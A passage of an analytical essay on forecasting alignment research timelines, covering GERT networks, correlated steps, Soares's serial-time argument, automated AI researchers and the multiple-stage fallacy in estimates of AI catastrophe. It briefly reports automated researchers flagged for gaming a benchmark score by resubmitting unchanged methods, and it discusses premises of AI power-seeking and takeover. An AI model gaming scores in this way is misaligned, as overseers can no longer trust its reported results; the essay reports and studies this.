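In GERT, this is a node with the INCLUSIVE-OR rule, which Pritsker splits into mutually exclusive cases. Here there is a 24% chance that only the explanation works, a 24% chance that only the detector works, and a 16% chance that both work, in which case the date is when the faster one finishes.

A second route saves more time when the routes' durations are more variable. Suppose both routes will eventually work and each has a constant success rate of 0.1 a year, so the wait for each is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 years. If both are pursued at once, the combined rate is 0.2 a year, and the first success arrives after 5 years on average. But if each route takes about 6 years with a standard deviation of 1.4, the faster one takes about 5.2 years on average, a saving of only 0.8 years. This is the reverse of merge bias, because the earlier of two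 finish times is on average earlier than either route's own average.

Most research routes can fail, so adding a second route in parallel raises the chance of success more than it shortens the expected time to success. If each route independently has a 40% chance of working and, when it works, takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 10 years, the second route raises the chance of success from 40% to 64%. The average time to a success falls only from 10 years to 8.75, because only one route works in three-quarters of the successful cases.

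Trying the routes one after the other also gives a 64% chance of success, and takes less work when the first one succeeds. But it takes longer, and someone has to decide when the first route has failed. That decision is easy if the step has a clear test, but hard without one, because researchers can always ask for another year.

Pritsker worked through an engineering example with figures from an article by Graham. A company wants an electrical control for a high-temperature system and investigates alternating-current and direct-current designs together. Electrical control has a 70% chance of being feasible. If it is, each design has a 60% chance of being suitable, so there is an 84% chance that at least one is. The finished unit then has a 70% chance of meeting the market price. The chance of getting an electrical unit to market is therefore $0.7 \times 0.84 \times 0.7 = 41\%$, compared with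 29% for one design alone. Successful cases take an average of 16 weeks of effort and about $77,000. A pneumatic design offered another route to market.

All these figures treat the routes as independent. If both approaches to the audit rested on the same mistaken assumption about how models represent aims, they would fail together, and the chance of success could be as low as 40%.

### What planners have done with it

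Enlow and Pritsker simulated two ways for three researchers to agree on the definition of a problem, with 400 runs of each. In one network, the researchers passed an idea back and forth before voting on it. In the other, they worked separately through three phases and then voted. They agreed on a definition in 54% of runs of the first network and 49% of the second, a difference too small to be reliable with that many runs. But successful runs took 588 time units on average when ideas circulated and 1,470 when they didn't. The structure of a network can therefore change the expected time to success by a factor of 2.5 while barely changing the chance of success. The inputs were illustrative, so the simulation isn't evidence about whether collaboration speeds up real research.

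They suggested choosing between projects by setting a minimum probability of finishing on time, but they calculated this probability only from the runs that succeeded, a mistake a planner could easily copy. A project with a 54% chance of success could pass a 90% threshold even though its overall chance of finishing on time was below 50%.

*Project Management Using GERT Analysis*, for example, applies GERT to an R&D project and simulates the network 1,000 times. The project had a 74.5% chance of success and an expected completion time of 419 days, and successful completion cost $473,000 on average. The longest run took 1,514 days, more than three and a half times the expected duration. A PERT calculation would not have included the 25.5% chance of failure.

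*Multiteam, Multiproject Research and Development Planning with GERT* describes another case, in which managers used the model's results to negotiate contracts and to plan staff, equipment and capital. They also looked for the stages where a better chance of success would save the most time and money. The model was judged satisfactory after use, but a model can be satisfactory for negotiating a contract without forecasting accurately.

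Staffing can affect a schedule as much as failure does. *R&D Project Planning with Q-GERT Network Modeling and Simulation* compares a series of projects that one team handles in turn with a series that two teams share. In the audit's network, A and C can start on the same day, which takes two teams. A single team doing all five steps in turn would need 13.25 years on average, even if nothing failed.

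VERT, the Venture Evaluation and Review Technique, is a later simulation tool that Moeller and Digman (1981), in *Operations Planning with VERT*, called more powerful than GERT because it simulates performance as well as time and cost. For an audit, this would help because a method that catches half of hidden aims might arrive years before one that catches nearly all of them, and a plain milestone can represent only one of the two. The clearest reported benefit comes from a use outside research. *Improving Industrial Readiness with Venture Evaluation and Review Technique (VERT)* describes planners using it to allocate maintenance money for ammunition production, where a "cursory analysis" indicated that spending $50,000 had saved several million dollars in inventory.

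Planners have also used networks to choose a route to a deadline that was already set. Berwald (1983) describes a plan for a commercial demonstration reactor by 2010 that would use inertial fusion, in which intense beams compress small fuel pellets. The planners interviewed experts and used a logic network to select the research that could meet the goal. No such reactor existed in 2010. A network that starts from the deadline can show which steps would have to go well, but not how likely that is.

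### Where the probabilities come from

A GERT estimate needs a chance for every branch, and for alignment research nobody has measured any of them. The loop shows which guesses matter for which answer. For a round of 6 years,

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{\text{pass}}{\text{pass} + \text{end}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{6}{1 - \text{return}}.$$

If the chance of returning to A rises from 30% to 50%, and passing stays six times as likely as ending, the average time rises from 8.6 years to 12 while the chance of success stays at 86%. If instead the chance of ending rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance of passing falls by 10 percentage points, the average time stays at 8.6 years and the chance of success drops to 71%. A forecaster who cares mostly about dates should therefore put the most effort into estimating the chance of returning to A.

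Records of past work would help, but a team would need many of them. Suppose a team found ten comparable attempts, three of which had gone back to an earlier step. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of going back would then run from 7% to 65%, which corresponds to an average time of 6.4 to 17 years. Alignment researchers may not have even ten comparable attempts at a step like B.

A single project can't test the forecast, because the 74.5% in *Project Management Using GERT Analysis* would be compatible with either outcome. Planners would need to compare recorded probabilities with outcomes across a collection of projects, including those that failed, much as Trietsch and Baker checked durations.

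More data wouldn't help with a step that nobody has thought of. A GERT network allows any number of returns to A, but only along arrows that somebody has drawn. If the audit turns out to need a sixth step, the 86% and the 8.6 years no longer apply, because they were calculated without it.

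## What happens to the estimate when steps depend on each other?

Nearly every calculation on the audit so far has assumed that one step's duration tells a forecaster nothing about another's. Real steps affect one another in at least four ways that the arrows in the diagram leave out:

- **A shared assumption.** Steps A and B both assume that models represent concepts in separate units. If that is only half true, both will run late.
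- **Shared people or computing power.** The diagram lets B and D run side by side, but the same specialists may have to do both.
- **An unfinished specification.** Nobody can say exactly what B involves until A has shown what the units look like.
- **A moving target.** Researchers study the models that exist, and developers keep replacing them.

### Shared assumptions

GAO gives the example of a technology whose maturity is uncertain. If planners have overestimated it, design, fabrication and testing will all take longer than planned. Correlation measures how closely two durations vary together. At 0, knowing one does not help predict the other, and at 1, they rise and fall in exact proportion.

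For steps in a row, correlation leaves the average alone, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The variance gains a term:

$$\sigma_{AB}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 between A and B, that path's standard deviation rises from 1.43 to 1.74 years. The path still takes 6 years on average, but the date by which it has a 90% chance of success moves from year 7.8 to year 8.2, because a quick B is now less likely to make up for a slow A.

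Correlation between the A–B path and the C–D path shortens the extra wait at the merge, because paths that run late together finish closer together. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the wait from 0.83 to 0.58 years and raises the chance that both paths are done by year 6 from 25% to 33%.

The table changes one thing at a time and leaves E independent. In the last row, every pair among A, B, C and D has a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if all four depended on the same assumption.

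| Correlation of 0.5 between | Expected finish (year) | Standard deviation (years) | 10% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8.08 | 1.28 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| A and B | 8.16 | 1.40 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| the two paths | 7.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| all four steps | 7.83 | 1.70 | 5.7 | 10.0 |

The expected finish never moves by more than a quarter of a year. Correlation within a path makes it later by spreading the two finish times apart, and correlation between paths makes it earlier by pulling them together. The range widens in every row. Most studies of project duration assume independent steps, and many also assume independent paths, according to *On path correlation and PERT bias* (Banerjee and Paul, 2008). For the audit, the first assumption makes the expected finish too early and the second makes it too late.

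GAO's house-building schedule behaves the same way. With a correlation of 0.9 between related trades, the median finish date moved from 25 to 24 February, while the date with an 80% chance of being met moved from 4 to 9 March.

Correlation also makes early results useful for predicting later ones. If A takes 4 years instead of the expected 2.5, a forecaster who assumes a correlation of 0.5 should raise the estimate for B from 3.5 years to about 4.6, while one who assumes independence would leave it unchanged.

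### Estimating the correlations

A network of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs, and few engineers could estimate the correlation for even one of them. The method in Van Dorp and Duffey (1999), *Statistical dependence in risk analysis for project networks using Monte Carlo methods*, requires much less from planners. They list the common risk factors, such as bad weather for steps that involve painting a ship outdoors, and assign each step to at most one. For each step, they then estimate what percentage of their uncertainty about it would disappear if they knew exactly how the factor would turn out.

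The answer sets how closely the step's duration follows the factor in a simulation. If a factor explains half the uncertainty, for example, then in runs where the factor is at its median, the step's duration lands between its 21st and 79th percentiles. In runs where the factor is at its 90th percentile, the duration can't fall below its 61st percentile. Steps that share a factor therefore tend to run long or short together, and nobody has to estimate the correlation between them directly.

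Van Dorp and Duffey tried this on an 18-step ship production schedule. The only common factor was engineering change orders, which are design revisions made during the work. They assumed that this factor explained 50% of the uncertainty in steps with narrow ranges and 75% in the others. The average completion time hardly changed, but the completion time with a 95% chance of being met rose from 151.2 to 159.3 days. In a 250-step shipyard network with several common factors, it rose from 383.7 to 420.8 days. They conceded that readers might think the percentages in the small example were too high, but said that the effect grew with the size of the network even when they assumed weaker dependence.

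The effect grows with the number of steps because independent errors cancel more completely when there are more of them. A forecaster can therefore make an estimate look more precise just by splitting steps. If B is cut into ten equal sub-steps, each with the same proportional uncertainty as B, and they are treated as independent, B's calculated standard deviation falls from 1.17 to 0.37 years, although nobody has learned anything about B.

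Trietsch and Baker prevent this with what they call linear association, in which each step's duration is its own independent time multiplied by a factor that the whole project shares, such as the team's general productivity or its habit of underestimating. If a hundred equal, independent steps each have a coefficient of variation of 1, their total has a coefficient of 0.1. If a shared factor with a coefficient of 0.3 multiplies all of them, the total has a coefficient of 0.32, and adding more steps can't bring it below 0.3.

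Field data support the idea. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, found that activity times are usually correlated and that linear association can account for the correlation. Planners estimate the shared factor from past projects, but this is hard for an alignment forecaster because one agenda provides only one observation of it. Guessing the shared factor is still better than guessing the ten correlations between the audit's five steps, or setting all ten to zero without saying so.

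### Shared people and unfinished specifications

Sharing specialists raises the average finish time much more than any row of the table does. If the same people must do B and then D, D has to wait for B even if C is ready. The longest chain becomes A, B, D and E, and the expected finish moves from 8.1 years to about 10.3. Correlation doesn't capture this delay, so the planner has to add the missing arrow from B to D or simulate the queue for people and machines.

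An arrow from A to B shows that B starts later, but not that today's estimate for B covers work nobody can yet describe. Suppose B would take 2 years if the units found in A are tidy and 5 if they are tangled, with even odds. The mean is 3.5 years, as in the original table, which is wrong in both cases. A forecaster should write down both cases and replace them with one when A finishes. Turning A's results into a precise question can take years, so it may also deserve its own box. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) describes this step as the main bottleneck on alignment research and reports that three of the five agendas of Africa's team still lacked the right precise questions.

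### Moving targets

A finished milestone can also need redoing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out that benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models, must be curated anew for each model because tasks get easier as models improve. In the audit, the test models from step C may be two generations old by the time they are used in step E.

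A simple model gives a feel for the cost. Suppose D needs three years' worth of valid results, the team produces one year's worth per year, and new models make a fixed share $\delta$ of the accumulated results obsolete each year. The step then takes

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1 - 3\delta)}{\delta} \text{ years}.$$

If 10% of the completed work goes out of date each year, D takes 3.6 years. At 20% it takes 4.6 years, at 30% it takes 7.7, and at a third or more the team never finishes. Doubling the team's speed therefore more than halves the time. At 30%, a team that works twice as fast finishes D in 2.0 years.

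Nobody has measured $\delta$ for alignment research, and it probably differs between kinds of result. The training methods Chen and colleagues studied still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they were developed on, so methods may stay useful longer than benchmarks do. But new generations of models differ from earlier ones in more than size.

### Soares's serial-time argument

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, used a toy model to argue that the order of work matters more than the amount. In his model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly human breadth of ability) takes 1,000 person-years. Of that work, 900 person-years split into five-year pieces that can all run at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 split into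 four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten any of them.

This is a critical-path argument. The four long pieces can run in parallel with each other and with everything else, so the whole agenda takes 25 years and the other 900 person-years of work have up to 20 years of slack. If AGI is 26 years away, the work finishes a year early. But if a research programme completes all 900 parallel person-years and also brings AGI two years closer by making AI more capable, the long pieces finish a year too late. Soares was answering researchers who justify work that speeds up AI by saying it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

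He expects the theory to be the serial part, especially finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He compares this to general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks both needed someone to spend years reworking the ideas. Observing how current models behave is more parallel, because many people can do it at once.

Soares called the model simplified, and its numbers are assumptions. If the long pieces took 15 years instead of 25, losing two years would do no harm. The slack also depends on having at least 36 people working effectively, because with fewer, the 900 person-years of work would take longer than 25 years and become the bottleneck. He also offered a less tidy version in which one person in ten does the right work, half the time. That raises the threshold to 720 people, which is a lot for a young field.

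The sharp cutoff comes from treating 25 years as exact. If each long piece instead takes 25 years on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 and independently of the others, the last one finishes around year 33 on average. The chance that all four are done by year 26 is then only about 9%, and losing two years cuts it to about 4%. That is still a serious loss, but it might be worth accepting if the programme gained something else of value.

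Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", because a skilled newcomer tends to start a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's. If so, extra researchers act like the alternative routes in a GERT network. If four independent attempts at the same piece of work each take 25 years, give or take 7.5, the first to succeed takes about 17 years on average. If success is more like waiting for an idea, with a constant one-in-25 chance each year, the first success comes after about 6 years on average. So the claim that researchers don't stack is much less discouraging for work that depends on an insight than for work that has to accumulate.

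### Can AI systems shorten serial work?

Work that extra people can't shorten might still go faster if the thinker were faster. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of a 25-year piece by a factor $s$ and humans do the rest at the old pace, the piece takes

$$25\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right) \text{ years}.$$

A tenfold speed-up of 80% of the work cuts the estimate to 7 years. Even an infinite speed-up of that 80% would leave 5 years, so the estimate depends mostly on what AI can't yet do.

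Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers would do the work much faster. He is optimistic about empirical work, which experiments can check, and more worried about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He hopes that automated empirical research will help automate the rest, but he lists running out of time as a serious way to fail even with such systems. Africa made a similar distinction in March 2026. He expected AI to almost fully automate the execution of well-specified tasks within 6 to 12 months, but only to about double productivity in turning vague concerns into precise questions, with no sudden jump for 18 months. He called the quantitative evidence on that second kind of work thin.

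Chen and colleagues tested the empirical half in a study from August 2026. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned five at a time to one of ten known failures, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The automated researchers read the literature, then repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. A run lasted up to 48 hours. The rules barred the automated researchers from copying answers from stronger models, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

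On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and on each one the automated researchers overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the automated researchers, because the humans had one attempt each, while the machine result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, but none became a reported result.

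When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the five automated researchers read each other's findings, the share of the possible improvement that the researchers achieved on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The evidence is weak because Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, but it suggests that automated researchers trying to raise a common score build on each other's work.

Soares could accept all of this, because the study automates work he already regarded as parallel. Each failure came with a definition and a set of scores, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Step C of the audit, building the test models, is the most similar to their work. If AI made C five times faster, its average would fall from 3 years to 0.6, but the expected finish would only move from 8.08 years to about 7.36, because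 the audit would still depend on A and B.

Even the empirical work may slow down. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on tasks for days, which would make each experiment slow too. Five automated researchers running 150 experiments of three days each would take three months, compared with at most two days for the half-hour experiments.

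## Is it a fallacy to multiply the chances of many steps?

A staged forecast gives each step a chance of success and multiplies the chances together. Five independent steps at 80% each have a 33% chance of all succeeding, and ten have an 11% chance. In March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this method tends to give estimates that are far too low. He called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and advised people not to use the method at all.

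### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast about the 2016 US presidential race. In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". It listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, from the early free-for-all through the first primaries to the collection of delegates and an "Endgame" at the convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, close to the 2% chance Silver gave him of winning the nomination.

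By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the odds on prediction markets were about 75%, and he won. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August, because Trump's success surprised many people, but he objected to the 50% for each of the last two stages. If Trump had already won early primaries, then Silver's picture of him as a weak candidate was wrong, and his chance of passing each later stage should have been above 50%.

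Correcting only that error still leaves the forecast too low. With 50% for each of the first four stages and the market's 75% for the last two together, the August figure rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's own review, in which he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". To reach that range, he would have needed about 70% on every stage, which gives 12%. Hardly anyone would have noticed the difference between 50% and 70% on a single stage, but over six stages it multiplies the result by more than seven.

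Other people who looked at the forecast instead blamed Silver for preferring a story about stages to the data. Silver admitted that his early numbers did not come from a statistical model, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed, and added that clear signs had pointed towards Trump for a long time. In *Did data journalism lose*, he wrote that FiveThirtyEight had "committed to a wrong path" with the six stages. Silver did raise his estimate of Trump's chances, though slowly. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that it was 12 or 13% in early January, before anyone had voted.

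### What Yudkowsky thinks goes wrong

Multiplication can't be the error, because for any events at all

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B),$$

where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it is a theorem. People who defend staged forecasts often start here, and say that the mistakes come from the numbers forecasters put in. Yudkowsky's list, which Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes at length, is mostly about those numbers too.

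Every factor after the first has to be a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Forecasters often use the chance they would give the step today instead. Yudkowsky thinks even people who know the rule adjust their estimates too little, because imagining four successes changes their minds much less than seeing them would.

Forecasters also treat optional stages as required. If one of the five steps at 80% has a 50% chance of being unnecessary, it blocks the agenda 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the overall chance rises from 33% to 37%. Yudkowsky didn't think this played a critical part in Silver's case, although Trump won enough delegates that the last stage, a convention fight, never took place.

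People prefer middling probabilities. Writing 95% or 99% feels presumptuous, especially to someone who has read about overconfidence, so the answer depends largely on the number of stages. If a step with an 80% chance is cut into four equal parts, each part should get about 95%. A forecaster who gives each part 80% lowers the chance of the whole step to 41% without having learned anything about it. A motivated sceptic can therefore make almost any proposition look unlikely by listing more stages.

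### One cause behind five steps

The conditioning error is easiest to see when the steps have a common cause, an underlying fact that makes them succeed or fail together. Suppose that an agenda has five steps and that all of them rely on the field's concepts, such as the idea that a model represents concepts in separate units. There is a 70% chance that the concepts are sound. If they are, each step has a 95% chance of success. If they aren't, each has 45%, because people sometimes succeed for reasons they have misunderstood. Taken alone, every step still has an 80% chance:

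$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.45 = 0.80.$$

But the chance that all five succeed is

$$0.7 \times 0.95^5 + 0.3 \times 0.45^5 \approx 0.55,$$

instead of 33%. A reviewer who checked the 80% for each step separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. The table shows what the chain rule needs in their place.

| Step | Chance of success, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Chance that the concepts are sound, once this step has succeeded |
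|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 87% | 91% |
| 3 | 91% | 96% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |

If the first four steps succeed, the forecast for the fifth should be 94%, because four successes would be strong evidence that the concepts are sound. The number looks overconfident if you forget that evidence. If the first step fails, the chance that the concepts are sound drops from 70% to about 18%, and the forecast for each of the other steps should drop from 80% to 54%.

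Estimating the common cause directly is easier than guessing five conditional probabilities. It also shows where the agenda is weak. Even if sound concepts guaranteed every step, the overall chance would be only about 71%, so the team would learn most by testing the concepts early.

Dependence between steps can also make the product of their standalone chances too high. If a team passes a milestone by weakening its test, that success makes the next step less likely.

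### Can a careful forecaster avoid the errors?

Yudkowsky's second example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the odds that cryonics would work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) lists about thirty things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to run him as a simulation. He had decided to pay for cryonics if the odds were better than 1 in 33. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

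Kaufman replied that he had already conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps, as he had noted in a footnote to the original. For example, his chance that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He knew it was hard to imagine that the earlier steps had succeeded, but he had tried. He rated the cost of simulating him as a small obstacle, for instance, because a society that had got that far would have cheap computers. He saw no serious alternative to the main route, since he gave physical revival of the frozen body less than a 0.1% chance. He conceded that his first version had too many entries for "other", which by themselves came to a 75% chance of failure, and he had fixed that. He also said he was not a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work.

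Kaufman's best evidence may be the results other people got from his list. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, six people filled it in, and their odds of success ranged from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500. So a long list doesn't force a low answer on people who are willing to enter small chances of failure. The list also showed that they disagreed most about whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. One person gave that a 0% chance of going wrong, and Kaufman gave it 95%. Without that entry, his odds would have been about 1 in 75.

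Conditioning on purpose may still not be enough. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog for estimating the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in five stages. The blogger put a 10% chance on nobody building superintelligent agents, 70% on ordinary training making them safe, 70% on better methods working if that failed, 60% on people shutting the systems down after a near miss, and 20% on the systems being unable to defeat humanity. That leaves

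$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 2.6\%.$$

The blogger said he knew about the fallacy and had conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. But he also wrote that taking "the outside view on each step" showed considerable uncertainty about many steps. Harms took this as a sign that he had committed the fallacy anyway, because a forecaster reasoning from inside one specific imagined world can't fall back on a general feeling of uncertainty about it.

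The second of the two 70% figures for alignment may be too high. If ordinary training has failed to make powerful systems safe, alignment has probably turned out to be hard, and the better methods may be less likely to work. Lowering their figure to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%. Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. One was deliberate misuse of an aligned system, which the blogger had mentioned separately and given 8%, three times his original total for the five stages.

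### The same error in reverse

Listing many ways an event could happen can make it look likely, just as listing many stages it must pass through makes it look unlikely. In an example from Harms, someone reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and feels that 99% is a cautious figure for any one year. Multiplying these figures gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance of catastrophe. Each year's chance of catastrophe was only 1%, but the total is high because it could happen in any of the hundred years.

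People defending a research portfolio can assume independence without writing any numbers down, usually by calling the case for success "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. If a field has twenty agendas, each with an independent 5% chance of solving the problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. But if the agendas all depend on the same concepts being sound, the chance could be far closer to 5%.

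### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the best-known staged estimate in AI. It concerns AI systems that make plans, outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, and understand what power would let them do. Each probability in the estimate is conditional on the earlier premises.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's chance |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
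| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned that people might fail to update on earlier premises when judging later ones, that extra premises might pull the total down, and that the conclusion might be true even if a premise is false. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. The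 range is this wide because differences in each premise compound. Six premises at 61% each give about 5%, and six at 86% each give about 40%.

Nate Soares thought these warnings did not go far enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of $n$ steps will drift towards an overall probability of 1 in $2^n$, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

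Carlsmith's three premises also multiply to about 5%, but this is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias. Soares tried the comparison on himself, and his quick numbers gave 77% for the three premises and 69% for the six. The extra stages lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was watching for the effect. That is far too little to explain the gap between 5% and 77%, and Soares spent most of his comments on other disagreements, such as whether governments would respond well to an early disaster.

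Soares proposed testing such an estimate by also breaking down the opposite outcome. Carlsmith's argument requires many things to go wrong, which favours survival. In Soares's illustration, many things must go right. Humanity survives to 2070 only if there are at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely. Someone who finds both lists reasonable has contradictory beliefs and has to work out which list is wrong.

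Carlsmith found this framing helpful but denied that survival needs all three. If the chance of surviving without all three were 30%, the total would be about 46% instead of 22.5%. His larger point was that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should be split into parts, and the chances of those parts multiplied. A forecast about one campaign should not be split finely if a single fact, such as Trump being an effective campaigner, drives every stage. In that case, he says, the forecaster should make that fact a separate premise, as the five-step example does with its 70% for sound concepts.

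Soares agreed that some arguments really do need many things to be true, but he and Carlsmith still disagreed about whether Carlsmith's argument was one of them. Carlsmith thought the difficulty of alignment was fairly unrelated to when powerful AI arrives, so a low product for those two premises would be right. He was more open to a link between trillion-dollar damage and full loss of control, and was considering revising that premise.

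### Do staged forecasts run low in practice?

Testing the claim would take a large set of resolved questions that forecasters had answered both directly and in stages. The people arguing about the fallacy did not produce such a set. Silver's forecast has resolved, but Yudkowsky chose it because it had gone wrong. Trump's win is about five times as likely if his true chance in August was 10% as it is if his chance was Silver's 2%. That is evidence against Silver's number, but only weak evidence about staged forecasts in general. Carlsmith's premises run to 2070, and cryonics may take longer to resolve.

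Kaufman made the same complaint in 2016 and asked for more examples. He offered one in which the method works, the conversion funnel. A business that wants to know how many people will complete a purchase estimates the share who get through each step and multiplies. Kaufman says this does much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures. The method suits this case better than research because a business can measure what share of the people who passed step three also passed step four, so it doesn't have to imagine the conditional probabilities. Alignment researchers have no such counts for their steps.

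There is some evidence that multiplying estimates for each step gives a different answer from estimating the whole directly. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, about Carlsmith's six premises. Their aggregated answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but the group's answer for all six being true together was 1%. Part of that gap may be statistical, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. No one knows whether 1% is closer to the truth than 0.2%.

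Commenters on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* discuss an experiment in which mechanics judged the causes of car failures. One commenter expected that splitting causes into smaller categories would keep raising the total estimated chance of failure. That would lower the estimated chance of success, as Yudkowsky claims. But nobody had checked the judgements against real breakdowns, so the experiment could not show which level of detail gave accurate estimates.

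On this evidence, it would be a mistake to double or triple every staged forecast automatically. There are good reasons to expect errors to make these forecasts too low, but no one has measured by how much.

### What carries over to durations

Durations add instead of multiplying, so each extra step lengthens the total, just as it would lower a probability. Forecasters tend to avoid very short durations as they avoid extreme probabilities, and they rarely write "two weeks" next to a research problem. If they give every sub-step at least six months, splitting step B of the audit into twelve successive parts raises its estimated length from a mean of 3.5 years to at least six. Treating optional steps as certain also inflates the total. Five successive steps of two years each take ten years, but if each has only an 80% chance of being needed, the expected total is eight.

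Omitting a step has the opposite effect, making the estimated duration too short and the estimated probability of success too high. For an agenda that no one has carried out before, omissions could easily outweigh the padding, so estimates made by adding up milestones aren't consistently too long or too short.

Ignoring a common cause makes the product of the steps' chances wrong. It leaves the expected total time right but makes the estimated range too narrow, as with the correlated durations of the audit. Suppose that each of the five steps takes 1.4 years if the concepts are sound and 3.4 years if they aren't. Each step averages two years, so the expected total is ten. The agenda will take either seven years or seventeen, with a 30% chance of seventeen. A forecaster who treats the steps as independent would put the chance of seventeen years at about 0.2%.

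Multiplying the chances of each step can also give the wrong answer when people forecast a deadline. Suppose a roadmap allows two years for each of five successive steps, and each step has an even chance of finishing within its two years. Multiplying gives 3%, but that is the chance that every step finishes within its own two years, which isn't necessary to finish the agenda within ten. If the durations are independent and vary symmetrically around two years, the chance of finishing within ten years is 50%, because quick steps can make up for slow ones.

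### Checks for a staged estimate

These can be applied to an estimate of either success or time, and most of them take a few minutes.

1. Write down a direct guess for the whole before calculating anything. If the staged answer is very different, find the step responsible before choosing between them.
2. For each step after the first, describe in a sentence what the earlier successes would have taught people. If the later numbers are no different from what one would have said without that sentence, they are probably not conditional.
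3. Ask which single fact would change most of the steps at once. Give that fact its own probability, and redo the estimate separately for the case where it is true and the case where it is false.
4. Suppose each step fails, and ask whether the goal could still be reached. If it could, add that route, and check that it does not rest on the same assumption as the original.
5. Merge the steps into half as many and estimate again. Then split one step into four. The answer should hardly move, and if it does, the number of steps is setting it.
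6. Build the opposite case in the same style, listing what has to go right if the original listed what has to go wrong. The two probabilities should add up to 100%.
7. For a duration, compare the range for the total with the ranges for the steps. If every step might take twice as long as expected but the total can hardly run 20% over, the estimate assumes that the steps' errors are unrelated.
8. Find out who chose the steps, and whether they wanted a high answer or a low one.

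## Do people estimate time better when they list the steps?

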